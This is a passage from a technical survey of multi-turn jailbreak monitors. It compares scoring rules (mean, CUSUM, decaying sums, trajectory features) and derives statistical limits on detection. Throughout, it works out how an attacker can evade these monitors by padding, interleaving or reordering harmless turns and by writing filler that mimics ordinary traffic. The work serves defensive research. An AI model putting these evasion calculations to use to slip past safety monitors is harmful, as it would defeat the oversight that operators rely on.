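Suppose a monitor scores each of an attacker's four turns 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker then repeats the attack twice, first with one harmless turn after each of the four and then with two. Each harmless turn scores 0. In the table, sₜ is the score of turn t. The figures for the sliding window, the decaying sum and CUSUM are the highest values each reaches. The last column shows an innocent conversation of 40 turns that each score 0.05.

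| Rule | Calculation | Attack alone | One harmless turn after each | Two harmless turns after each | Innocent, 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of scores ÷ number of turns | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | As above, with weights rising from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Share of suspicious turns | Turns scoring at least 0.3 ÷ number of turns | 100% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
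| Sliding window | Sum over the last three turns | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Decaying sum | cₜ = 0.85cₜ₋₁ + sₜ | 1.59 | 1.31 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| Maximum | Highest score of any turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Running total | Sum of all scores | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM | Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

An attacker can lower the first three scores as far as they like by adding enough harmless turns. The sliding-window score has a minimum, because some window always contains at least one attack turn, but the attacker can reach it by putting just two harmless turns between consecutive attack turns.

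Harmless turns have no effect on the running total. However, the innocent conversation also reaches 2.0, as the last column shows, so a limit low enough to catch the attack would flag anyone who chats for long enough.

CUSUM avoids this by subtracting a fixed allowance, here 0.1, at every turn. The innocent conversation never rises above zero, but CUSUM also subtracts 0.1 from the attacker's score at each harmless turn. With a smaller allowance of 0.04, the attack with two harmless turns after each step would still reach 1.6. But an innocent conversation scoring 0.05 per turn would then gain 0.01 per turn and reach the same score after 160 turns. The best allowance depends on how long the service's ordinary conversations are.

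CUSUM may do more to prevent false alarms than to catch attacks. When Yan and colleagues removed it from *SafeDream*, recall rose from 88.7% to 93.8%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 7.9% to 13.8%. They chose CUSUM partly because of a 1986 proof that it detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. That proof assumes that the scores change once and stay changed, but an attacker who alternates hostile and harmless turns violates this assumption.

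The maximum looks best in the table only because no turn in the innocent conversation happens to score high. If each harmless turn has a 1% chance of crossing the limit, independently of the others, a harmless 40-turn conversation has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, chance of a false alarm. The maximum also gives four suspicious turns the same score as one.

### Where the harmless turns come

The averages in the table describe finished conversations, whereas a live monitor recalculates after every turn. If an attacker opens with a hostile turn, the mean is immediately 0.5, and a monitor with a limit of 0.4 would stop the conversation. The attacker therefore has to put the harmless turns first to keep the mean down.

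Later harmless turns also can't help an attacker if an alarm is permanent. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a monitor that refuses everything after its first refusal. Without this feature, the success rate of one automated attack rose from 1.59% to 5.15%. They acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too strict for a general-purpose chatbot, since one false alarm ends the conversation.

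THRD has another protection against harmless turns. It rates each request from 1 to 5 and adds a penalty if a language model classified the earlier conversation as unsafe. The penalty applies in full when the current request looks completely harmless and not at all when the request already has the top rating. A harmless question therefore can't cancel earlier suspicion by itself, though it may still affect how the language model classifies the conversation next time.

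### Corll's proof and formula

Corll gives a short proof of why averages fail to register persistence. With weights wₜ, the weighted average is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A weighted average of turn scores can never exceed the highest score in it. If every turn has the same score, the average equals that score, whether the conversation has one turn or twenty. A monitor with a limit of 0.7 will therefore never flag a conversation in which each turn scores 0.5. Corll wrote nine attacks by hand, and five of them scored only 0.3 to 0.5 under this rule, despite having a suspicious phrase in every user message.

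Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn and adds to it:

score = highest turn + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × extra categories + bonuses

The monitor looks for phrases in several categories. For example, a claim to have special authority scores 0.3, and an attempt to give the model a new role scores 0.5. Each category after the first counts as extra, and the monitor adds bonuses for rising scores and repeated messages. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7.

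If the four attack turns in the example all use the same category, they score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. Adding one harmless turn after each halves the share of attack turns and lowers the score to 0.725, which is still high enough to block. Adding two after each lowers the score to 0.65, and the attack passes. If the attack uses two categories and its highest-scoring turn is still at 0.5, the attacker needs more than 32 harmless turns to get below the limit. With three categories, the score starts at 0.8, and no number of harmless turns can bring it below the limit.

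Attacks that use only 0.3 phrases are much easier to hide. They score just 0.75 even when every turn contains one, so a single harmless turn takes any attack of up to seven turns below the limit. In Corll's tests of different settings, raising the multiplier for the share of matching turns from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because attacks with a 0.3 phrase in every turn then scored exactly 0.7, the limit. One harmless turn would have put those attacks back below it.

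At the chosen setting of 0.45, the formula had 90.8% recall and a 1.2% false positive rate. Corll attributes 39 of the 54 misses to attackers using only phrases that score 0.3, and in too few turns. The other 15 were gradually escalating attacks whose harmless opening turns lowered the share of matching turns. The test had 100 gradually escalating attacks, so these openings hid about 15% of them, though nobody had designed the openings to evade the formula.

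The recall figure also reflects how Corll made the attacks. Nearly all combine hostile sentences from a collection of single-message jailbreaks, selected from the same categories that the monitor looks for. Recall was 0% on two other collections, where the attackers used innocent language, and no scoring rule can help when every turn scores zero. Corll leaves these collections out of the main results because matching phrases can't detect a gradual change of subject.

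Another test used 60 conversations, each with one suspicious message among several harmless ones. Corll labelled these conversations harmless, and the formula correctly let them all through. But a one-turn attack with a little padding has the same pattern of scores, so the formula can't tell it apart from a harmless conversation.

### Harmless turns that do not score zero

Real harmless turns rarely score exactly zero, which can help either the attacker or the monitor. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a detector that averages a harm score over the whole text of a request. Adding four harmless sentences to a harmful request reduced detection to 81%, and adding eight reduced it to 6%. The attack success rate rose to 90%.

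However, the average levelled off near the average score of the added sentences, which was well above the detector's normal level for harmless requests. After the threshold was reset to allow 1% false positives, the detector caught every harmful request in the test, even with 256 added sentences. Much of the apparent weakness of averaging therefore came from a badly chosen threshold. An attacker might still write filler that scores unusually low. A second detector, which gave low-scoring text almost no weight, kept the same score however much filler was added.

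Unusually innocent turns matter more in the version of CUSUM that Yan and colleagues use. It converts each risk score r to log-odds, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), and then subtracts κ, the average for harmless conversations. Suppose κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.05. A turn with a risk of 0.5 adds 3 to the total, but one with a risk of 0.001 subtracts 3.9. Four attack turns in a row would bring the total to 12. Adding one such harmless turn after each would return the total to zero, so it would never exceed 3. An attacker may not be able to produce these scores, though. The monitor reads activations that reflect the whole conversation, so a harmless question soon after a hostile one might still look risky.

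A refusal can also lower a score. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) uses a decaying sum to detect users who want help manipulating someone in a relationship. The sum keeps 85% of its value from one turn to the next and triggers an alarm at 6. A safe refusal subtracts 4, and a reply that helps to isolate the victim adds 3. Three such harmful replies in a row would bring the sum to 3, 5.6 and then 7.7, which triggers the alarm. If the model refused once between the second and third, the sum would be only 3.6 after the third. Subtracting for refusals makes sense if the aim is to measure how much help the user has received, but a user who keeps trying after a refusal is arguably more suspicious. The monitor also reacts to any single turn that scores at least 5 and to certain serious signs, which limits the problem.

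### When harmless steps have a direction

A running total has a related problem when scores can be positive or negative. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up changes in an AI agent's activations along a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. The total equals the net movement in that direction since the start, as it does for the similar monitor in *NeuroFilter*.

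The tests covered six models and two kinds of attack. In the first kind, every turn advanced the attack, and the basic monitor caught all of them. In the second, hostile instructions made up only about a quarter of the messages and tool results that the monitor scored, and it caught 7 to 40% of the attacks. The ordinary steps had steadily lowered the monitor's total. In 45% of these attacks on one model, and in all of them on another, the total peaked before the attack had begun.

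Wang and colleagues then adjusted the direction so that harmless steps averaged about zero along it and varied less. Detection of the second kind of attack rose to between 60% and 85%, with no false alarms. Both adjustments were necessary. In a test on one model, correcting only the average raised detection from 33% to 45%, but the monitor flagged 20% of harmless sessions. Chance variation from one harmless step to the next can also add up.

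These results suggest that much of the dilution came from a correctable fault in the scores. But each model's test had only 40 attacks and 40 harmless sessions, so even with no false alarms, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 7%. The harmless steps also came from ordinary tasks, whereas an attacker could look for steps that lower the total.

The same remedy may not work for other detectors. When Sheta and colleagues tried to remove harmless directions from their detector's signal, its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 in a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations. They concluded that the harmless and hostile signals overlapped.

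### Dilution before the scores are combined

Harmless turns can still dilute the maximum score if each score covers several turns. Sheta and colleagues joined neighbouring user messages into windows, scored each window and kept the highest score. On attacks written by people, the AUROC was 0.81 with one message per window, 0.76 with three and 0.74 with the whole history. The gap was wider for conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUROC was 0.86 with single messages and 0.74 with the whole history.

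They attribute the decline to harmless text obscuring the hostile part. But the order reversed when they applied the method to another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Using the whole history gave the best result on that model, although at 0.59 it was not much better than chance. An operator therefore can't assume a short window is always best.

Dilution can also affect language models that read a whole conversation, even though they don't calculate an average. *LongGuard* (2026) measured attention, which determines how much each part of a text influences a model's output, in six safety models. As harmless text lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, attention on unsafe content rose, so length alone did not cause the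 drop.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a detector that takes the maximum at a much finer scale, keeping the highest-scoring token for each of several learned signals. This prevents averaging over a long text from hiding a small harmful passage. Such a detector could still miss harm that no single passage contains, as with the museum visitor's three questions.

### Blocking on any one alarm

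A monitor can also take the maximum across different kinds of evidence. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make four separate checks: what the request would achieve, whether the user is claiming special authority, whether the conversation is escalating and whether the draft reply is harmful. An alarm from any check blocks the turn, even if the other three results are reassuring.

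The table compares attack success rates on 50 jailbreak conversations written by people and 50 automated attacks that split up the request. Guida and colleagues built the THRD-style and TCA-style monitors themselves from published descriptions. The THRD-style monitor keeps a decaying risk score, and the TCA-style monitor rescores the whole conversation at each turn.

| Defence | Attacks written by people | Split requests |
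|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% |
| Granite Guardian, which checks messages separately | 26% | 20% |
| THRD-style | 40% | 20% |
| TCA-style | 50% | 24% |
| Cognitive Firewall | 14% | 2% |
| Cognitive Firewall without the reply check | 32% | 16% |

Of the human-written attacks, 7 succeeded against the Cognitive Firewall, 20 against the THRD-style monitor and 25 against the TCA-style one. Guida and colleagues argue that combining evidence into a single score weakens a brief warning sign. The gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the scoring rule may not be the main cause.

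The THRD-style monitor lacked the original's separate check on the model's replies. When Ma and colleagues removed that check from their own system, the success rate of one attack rose from 1.59% to 17.07%. It is therefore fairer to compare the THRD-style monitor with the Cognitive Firewall without its reply check. The difference then shrinks to 16 successful attacks versus 20, and to 8 versus 10 for split requests. With only 50 attacks of each type, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

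The test also favoured the Cognitive Firewall because Guida and colleagues had developed its instructions on some of the same conversations. They ran the rival monitors only once. In five runs of their own system, the success rate on human-written attacks averaged 11%, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

Blocking on any alarm should produce more false alarms in long conversations, but Guida and colleagues did not measure this. The Cognitive Firewall refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, each of them a single message. The escalation check is inactive on the first turn, so this test doesn't show how often it would interrupt an innocent conversation. That check caused 27 of the 43 blocks on the attacks written by people.

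### What harmless turns do to a path

Trajectory features respond to harmless turns much as scoring rules do. The next table uses the four-turn path from (3, 0) to (−3, 0) that illustrated the features earlier, with one harmless turn added between the third and fourth. The added turn stays on the current subject at (0, 4), makes a short detour to (0, 2), or returns to the opening subject at (3, 0).

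| Feature | Original path | Same subject | Short detour | Opening subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest step | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total path length | 12 | 12 | 12.6 | 18 |
| Mean step | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Largest change of pace, up or down | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Lowest similarity to the previous turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Straight-line distance from start to end | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Straight-line distance ÷ path length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

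A change of subject lowers the mean step only if it adds less to the total path than the current mean, which is 4 here. The short detour adds 0.6, so the mean falls. The return to the opening subject adds 6, so the mean rises.

A monitor that uses both the mean and the total therefore leaves the attacker fewer options. Long detours increase the total, and short ones lower the mean but never reduce the total. Staying on the same subject does not change the total, but it makes the conversation stop and start, which shows up as a large change of pace. In this example the short detour is the best disguise, but the attacker has to find a harmless message close to the route the attack was already taking.

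Limiting the total brings back the running total's false alarms in long conversations. Dividing by the number of turns corrects for these false alarms but lets the attacker lower the score by adding harmless turns. A classifier can learn a compromise from examples, but the right one will depend on the service's ordinary traffic. If the monitor reads activations that reflect the whole conversation, returning to the opening subject won't return the path to its starting point, and the attacker will find the effect harder to predict.

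### Changing the order

Reordering the turns of a finished conversation does not change the mean, the share of suspicious turns, the maximum or the running total, provided each turn keeps its score. It can change CUSUM, which depends on how closely the suspicious turns follow one another. With four turns at 0.5 and four at zero, the peak CUSUM ranges from 1.2 to 1.6 depending on their order.

Harmless turns most easily disrupt rules that detect steady escalation. Corll's formula adds 0.2 if the scores rise at every step over at least the last three turns. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 qualify, but one harmless turn before the last breaks the sequence. If the attacker shuffles three turns with different scores, only one of the six possible orders qualifies. THRD's version adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three turns, so level scores also count, but a harmless turn can still interrupt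 the pattern.

Some of the path features that Ozmen and Majumdar found informative also depend on the order of turns, such as steady movement in one direction, slow fluctuations, and sudden shifts concentrated at particular turns. Ozmen and Majumdar did not test whether shuffling the turns removes the signal.

A monitor that loses the evidence from turn order can still detect attacks if it has other evidence. Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before their monitor's language model read it, and the attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on another. Most of the useful evidence was evidently in the turns' content. But the chatbot under attack still received the turns in their original order, so the experiment doesn't show how well a shuffled attack would work.

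Whether an attack still works after its turns are reordered probably depends on the type of attack. The museum's visitor can ask about the building, the water and the light in any order and still solve the riddle. Crescendo builds each request on the model's previous reply, so shuffling the turns could easily ruin it. A rule that looks for escalation is therefore better suited to attacks like Crescendo, which are hard to reorder, than to split requests, which may never escalate.

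## How much harmless conversation it would take to hide an attack

An operator can replace a weak scoring rule with a better one, but no rule can find evidence that the turns don't contain. The best possible monitor would know how often harmless turns and attack turns produce each score and how many attack turns to expect, but not where they are. According to statistical theory, even this monitor would do little better than guessing if an attacker added enough ordinary turns.

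### Why cover works

Suppose a museum visitor needs to ask five questions about the riddle to work out the answer, and one in five questions from ordinary visitors is also about the riddle. The monitor can tell only whether a question is about the riddle. If the visitor asks all five in a row, that is strong evidence of an attack, because only 0.03% of harmless five-turn conversations consist entirely of riddle questions.

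Now suppose the visitor scatters the five questions at random through a conversation of 200 turns and behaves like an ordinary visitor in the other 195. A harmless conversation of that length has 40 riddle questions on average, and this one has 44. But the count in harmless conversations has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so 44 isn't unusual. The monitor's best option is to set a limit on the count. If it flags conversations with at least 43 riddle questions, it catches about 61% of these attacks but also flags 33% of harmless conversations, a gap of 28 percentage points.

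In a conversation of 5,000 turns, the averages are 1,000 and 1,004, the standard deviation is 28, and the best possible gap is about 6 points. The attacker's surplus stays at four questions, while the chance variation grows with the square root of the conversation's length.

### A limit on every monitor

The same reasoning works for any evidence that a turn provides. Let H(z) be the probability that a harmless turn produces the observation z, which could be a score, an embedding or the full text, and let P(z) be the probability for an attack turn. The chi-squared divergence measures how much they differ:

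χ² = Σ (P(z) − H(z))² ÷ H(z)

The sum covers every possible observation. In the museum, all attack turns and 20% of harmless turns are about the riddle, so χ² = (1 − 0.2)²/0.2 + (0 − 0.8)²/0.8 = 4.

Suppose the conversation has n independent turns and k of them, at random positions, belong to the attack. The limit follows in four steps, adapted from a proof about hidden radio messages in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012).

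1. Each turn has a probability k/n of belonging to the attack, so its observations follow the mixture M = (1 − k/n)H + (k/n)P. The difference between M and H is k/n times the difference between P and H. The chi-squared divergence squares this difference, so between M and H it is only (k/n)²χ².
2. The relative entropy D = Σ M(z) ln(M(z) ÷ H(z)) is the average evidence that one turn provides of an attack. It is never larger than the chi-squared divergence, as *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains, so it is at most k²χ²/n².
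3. Relative entropies of independent turns add up, so the total for n turns is at most k²χ²/n.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, no monitor's recall can exceed its false positive rate by more than the square root of half this total.

The result is

recall − false positive rate ≤ √(k²χ² ÷ 2n)

A monitor that raised alarms at random would have a gap of zero. With k = 5 and χ² = 4, the limit is √(50/n), so the gap is at most 0.5 at 200 turns and 0.1 at 5,000.

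The first step treats k as an average. If the attack has exactly k turns, the turns are not independent, but the same limit follows from a method that *On combinatorial testing problems* (Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues, 2009) applies to normally distributed data. The method compares two random placements of the k attack turns, which share Z positions. The chi-squared divergence for the whole conversation is the average of (1 + χ²)ᶻ, minus 1. Each position in one placement has a k/n chance of being in the other, so the average of (1 + χ²)ᶻ is at most (1 + kχ²/n)ᵏ, and therefore at most e^(k²χ²/n). The relative entropy is at most the logarithm of that average, so it is at most k²χ²/n, as before.

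### How the cover grows

To guarantee a gap of at most g, an attacker with k attack turns needs n = k²χ² ÷ 2g² turns in total. Doubling the number of attack turns therefore quadruples the conversation's length. The table uses χ² = 4 and takes its range of k from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), where split-up attacks on AI agents have 3 to 13 steps, with a median of 7.

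| Attack turns | Total turns for a gap of at most 0.5 | Total turns for a gap of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 7 | 392 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 800 | 20,000 |
| 13 | 1,352 | 33,800 |

These lengths are sufficient but not necessary. In the museum, the actual gaps at 200 and 5,000 turns were 0.28 and 0.06. The second step is part of the reason the lengths are longer than needed. When attack turns are rare, the relative entropy is only about half the chi-squared divergence (Bloch 2015, *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*), so about half as many turns would be enough.

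The conversation must also be longer if the attack turns are easier to recognise. If a filter flags a share p of attack turns and a share q of harmless ones, an inequality in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) implies that χ² is at least (p − q)² ÷ (q(1 − q)). χ² equals this value when the filter's verdicts are the only evidence. In that case, a filter that flags 90% of attack turns and 1% of harmless ones gives χ² = 80, and hiding five attack turns with the same guarantees would take 4,000 or 100,000 turns. If the filter flags 50% of attack turns and 10% of harmless ones, it would take 89 or about 2,200 turns.

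### The square-root law

For a fixed gap, the number of attack turns that an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the conversation's length. Similarly, Bash and colleagues proved that a sender hiding a radio message in noise can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. If the message grows faster than that, either the listener eventually detects it almost with certainty or the recipient can't read it reliably. In steganography, which hides messages in images and other files, a file four times as large hides only twice as much at the same risk of detection, according to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021).

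The laws have a common cause. Halving the share of attack turns cuts the evidence in each turn to a quarter. The conversation is then twice as long, so the total evidence falls by half.

But the square-root law assumes that the sender cannot change the cover. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that a sender who can rewrite the cover can hide an amount proportional to its length, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also notes that the law is not universal. This exception matters a great deal for attacks on chatbots, because the attacker writes the harmless turns too.

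The museum visitor could choose the topic of each turn at random, asking one of the five attack questions with probability 1/5 and otherwise a question about something else. Riddle questions would then be exactly as common as in harmless conversations, so a monitor that tracks only the topic would have no evidence of an attack. Asking all five questions would take 25 turns on average, not 200. In general, if no observation is more than R times as likely in an attack turn as in a harmless one, an attack of k turns can be hidden in a conversation of kR turns on average. The attacker has to know what ordinary traffic looks like to the monitor and write filler that makes the conversation as a whole match it. This is much harder when the monitor reads the full text or activations.

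### Deciding after every turn

A live monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm before the conversation ends. The theory of such decisions began with the statistician Abraham Wald, whose sequential test adds ln(M(z) ÷ H(z)) to a total after each observation. The test raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit and clears the case if it reaches a lower one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

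For a recall of r and a false positive rate of f, the average number of turns in an attack before a decision is at least

(r ln(r/f) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − f))) ÷ D

where D is again the relative entropy per turn. The numerator is 3.8 for 90% recall and 1% false positives. With no harmless turns in between, the museum attack has D = ln 5 = 1.61, and three riddle questions are enough. If only one turn in 40 belongs to the attack, D falls to 0.0012 and the test needs about 3,100 turns, including 78 attack turns. An attack that needs five would have ended long before.

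Wald's test also has a flaw as a monitor, because an attacker could open with harmless turns until the test cleared the conversation. E. S. Page's CUSUM avoids this because it never clears a conversation and never lets its running total fall below zero. If the operator accepts one false alarm in every 1,000 harmless turns, CUSUM takes roughly ln(1,000) ÷ D turns to detect an attack. In the museum example, that is four or five turns if the attacker adds no harmless ones, and about 18 if half of the turns are harmless. At that rate, the attacker could ask all five attack questions in ten turns, probably before CUSUM detected the attack.

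CUSUM's guarantees apply when the monitor adds up true log-likelihood ratios, which are negative on average during harmless conversation, so the total tends to fall. The version Yan and colleagues use subtracts only the average harmless score, so its total has no tendency to fall, and chance variation could slowly push it up in long harmless conversations.

### When cover is not enough

If an attack turn contains something that never occurs in harmless turns, H(z) is zero and χ² is infinite, so no amount of cover can hide the attack. If every attack turn contains something that occurs in one harmless turn in 10,000, χ² is 9,999, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 for five attack turns would take about 500,000 turns. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, similarly conclude that signals too rare for the square-root law can still be detected if each one is strong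 enough. An attacker therefore has to make each attack turn resemble a harmless one before padding or interleaving can help.

The turns of a real conversation also depend on one another. This alone doesn't defeat the attacker, since researchers have extended the steganography law to some kinds of dependent cover. But a sudden change of subject may be unusual even if both subjects are common, and an attack turn may leave traces in the activations a monitor reads on later turns. The attack turns also have to add up to one dangerous answer, while a harmless conversation might include 40 questions on sensitive subjects without any five of them doing so. A monitor such as TurnGate, which checks whether the answers so far are sufficient to cause harm, can use this connection between the attack turns. The limit above doesn't apply to such a monitor because the proof assumes the attack turns are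 unrelated.

Adding harmless conversation can also make the attack fail. After hundreds of unrelated messages, a model may lose track of an argument or no longer have access to its beginning. This would hurt an attack such as Crescendo more than a split request like the museum visitor's, because the visitor can remember the earlier answers even if the chatbot can't.

Finally, the calculation compares an attack with harmless conversations of the same length, but a 5,000-turn conversation is itself suspicious. The longest real chats in Hu and colleagues' test had 86 messages, or about 43 turns if the user and model alternated. Published tests provide little evidence about monitoring longer conversations. For example, *SpecGuard* (2026), which describes another multi-turn detector, puts every conversation of five or more turns in its longest group. An operator could limit the length of conversations,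 or apply a stricter threshold to the few that last hundreds of turns.

### Weak monitors need far less cover

All the lengths so far assume a monitor that makes perfect use of its evidence. Real monitors must estimate H and P from examples, and many use rules that discard information. In the earlier comparison of scoring rules, eight harmless turns cut the mean score by two thirds, so a monitor that relies on the mean could miss an attack that the best monitor would still catch easily.

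Pramod and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random harmless tasks between the steps of an attack made the attack harder for monitors to recognise. Their own benchmark includes a harder set of attacks, with a 50% chance of a harmless request in each gap between steps. A typical seven-step attack in this set has about three harmless requests, compared with the 385 in the table above. Tests with so few harmless requests can reveal that a monitor is weak, but not how it would perform near the theoretical limit.

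A better rule can be simple. For normally distributed scores, Addario-Berry and colleagues show that a plain sum, with a limit suited to the conversation's length, is close to the best possible test unless k² is small compared with n. For rarer signals, Cai and Wu recommend higher criticism, which compares the number of high scores with the number expected by chance at many thresholds. For very large n, it performs nearly as well as theory allows, and using it doesn't require knowing how common or strong the signals are. A conversation with a few dozen turns may be too short for that result to apply.

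### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, which limits how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are attacks, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 attacks but also about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

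Axelsson made this argument about monitors for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, so false positives matter far more than recall. Axelsson took studies of power stations and factories to suggest that staff stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms are false.

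This problem is often hard to see in tests of AI monitors because attacks are so common in the test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors had a fairly good AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 2,500 false alarms for every true one.

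Conversation monitors face the same difficulty. *SpecGuard* reports false positive rates of 4 to 24% for six existing defences on two collections of multi-turn attacks. Pramod and colleagues allow a rate of up to 10%, which at that limit would produce about 100,000 false alarms in the example. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of cases are misuse, 800 times the rate in the example, and still finds no language model that balances missed cases and false alarms well enough for reliable use.

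An operator can pass flagged conversations to a second monitor. If the second monitor also had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag 81 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations. But two monitors that read the same conversation will probably make some of the same mistakes, and the theoretical limit applies to the pair as a whole. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers waiting before acting on an alarm. Waiting can reduce the cost of false alarms, but it also gives an attacker time to finish.

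The operator's need to avoid false alarms also reduces the cover an attacker needs. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall from 90% to 98% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The monitor would catch eight more attacks at the cost of 40,000 more false alarms, so few operators would make the change. When the false positive rate f has to stay low, the chi-squared divergence gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality:

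recall ≤ f + √(f × (e^(k²χ²/n) − 1))

The table shows how many turns guarantee a given gap between recall and the false positive rate, again with five attack turns and χ² = 4.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million harmless conversations | Total turns for a gap of at most 0.5 | Total turns for a gap of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 200 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 56 | 549 |
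| 1% | 10,000 | 31 | 145 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19 | 42 |

An operator whose staff can review only 1,000 false alarms per million conversations would have to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%. An attacker could then reduce the monitor's recall to about 10% with a 42-turn conversation, which is no longer than the longest real chats in Hu and colleagues' test.

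## What tests against adapting attackers have found

The limits in the previous section apply to an attacker who knows exactly how ordinary conversation looks to the monitor and can imitate it. Real attackers know less, but real monitors also fall short of the ideal, and only an experiment can show which matters more. In such an experiment, the attacker must respond to the monitor and still get the forbidden result. TurnGate's live attacker came fairly close to this, since it could see when it was blocked and try another route. The automated attackers in *NeuroFilter* responded to the agent's replies but had no access to the monitor's readings, and Kulkarni only simulated suppression on stored activations.

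Other published results don't settle whether an adaptive attacker can evade trajectory monitors. The attack success rate for TRACE is an average over seven attack methods, but an adaptive attacker would use whichever worked best or develop a new one. *SpecGuard* compares defences on two collections of stored multi-turn attacks, which can't change in response to a monitor.

### A guarantee about future attacks

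Conf-Guard, the monitor that Zhang and colleagues designed, calculates a new score after each reply, before the user sees it. Here a low score is suspicious, and the monitor ends the conversation the first time the score falls to a threshold λ or below. The operator chooses γ, the share of future attacks to stop in time, and collects n past attacks, noting the turn at which each one succeeded. The threshold is the smallest λ for which

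(1 ÷ n) × Σ 1[τ(Zᵢ, λ) ≤ τ*ᵢ] ≥ γ(n + 1) ÷ n

Zᵢ is the ith past attack, τ(Zᵢ, λ) is the last turn that the user would have seen with threshold λ, and τ*ᵢ is the last turn before the first jailbroken reply. The bracket equals 1 if the monitor would have stopped the attack in time and 0 otherwise. The monitor must therefore stop at least γ(n + 1) of the past attacks in time. It ends fewer conversations when λ is smaller, so choosing the smallest λ that meets this requirement keeps false refusals down.

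With nine past attacks and γ = 0.8, the threshold has to stop eight of the nine. Each attack has a lowest threshold that would have stopped it in time. If the next attack comes from the same pool as the past nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked by that number. It escapes only in the last two places, so the monitor stops it with a probability of at least 0.8.

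A guarantee of γ requires at least γ ÷ (1 − γ) past attacks, which is 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the formula sets the threshold so high that the monitor ends every conversation at the start. Above the minimum, modest samples seem to work well. In one test, 60 past attacks gave results very close to those from 416.

### What happens when attackers change

Exchangeability is the assumption that the next attack is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' example, it would hold for a developer who hires red teams at random from a fixed pool.

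Deployment can easily break the assumption. Attackers who keep trying until something works have, in effect, chosen a next attack that falls in one of the last two places. If a share ε of attackers switches to a method the monitor never stops, the guaranteed share falls from γ to (1 − ε)γ. For example, if 30% of attackers switch, a 95% guarantee falls to 66.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tried a milder change, calibrating the threshold on 10 attack strategies and testing it on three others, including Crescendo. The guarantee failed in some versions of the monitor, such as the one built on the classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2. They did not pick the three strategies for their ability to evade the monitor, so an attacker who picked strategies that way could cause a larger failure.

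An operator can recalibrate with newly discovered attacks, but the new guarantee covers only attackers who behave like those already caught or reported. Zhang and colleagues mention statistical corrections for changes in attackers' behavior but leave them to future work. Giving some past attacks more weight than others can help if the mix of methods changes, but not if an attacker uses a method unlike any in the past attacks.

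### The attacker that Conf-Guard faced

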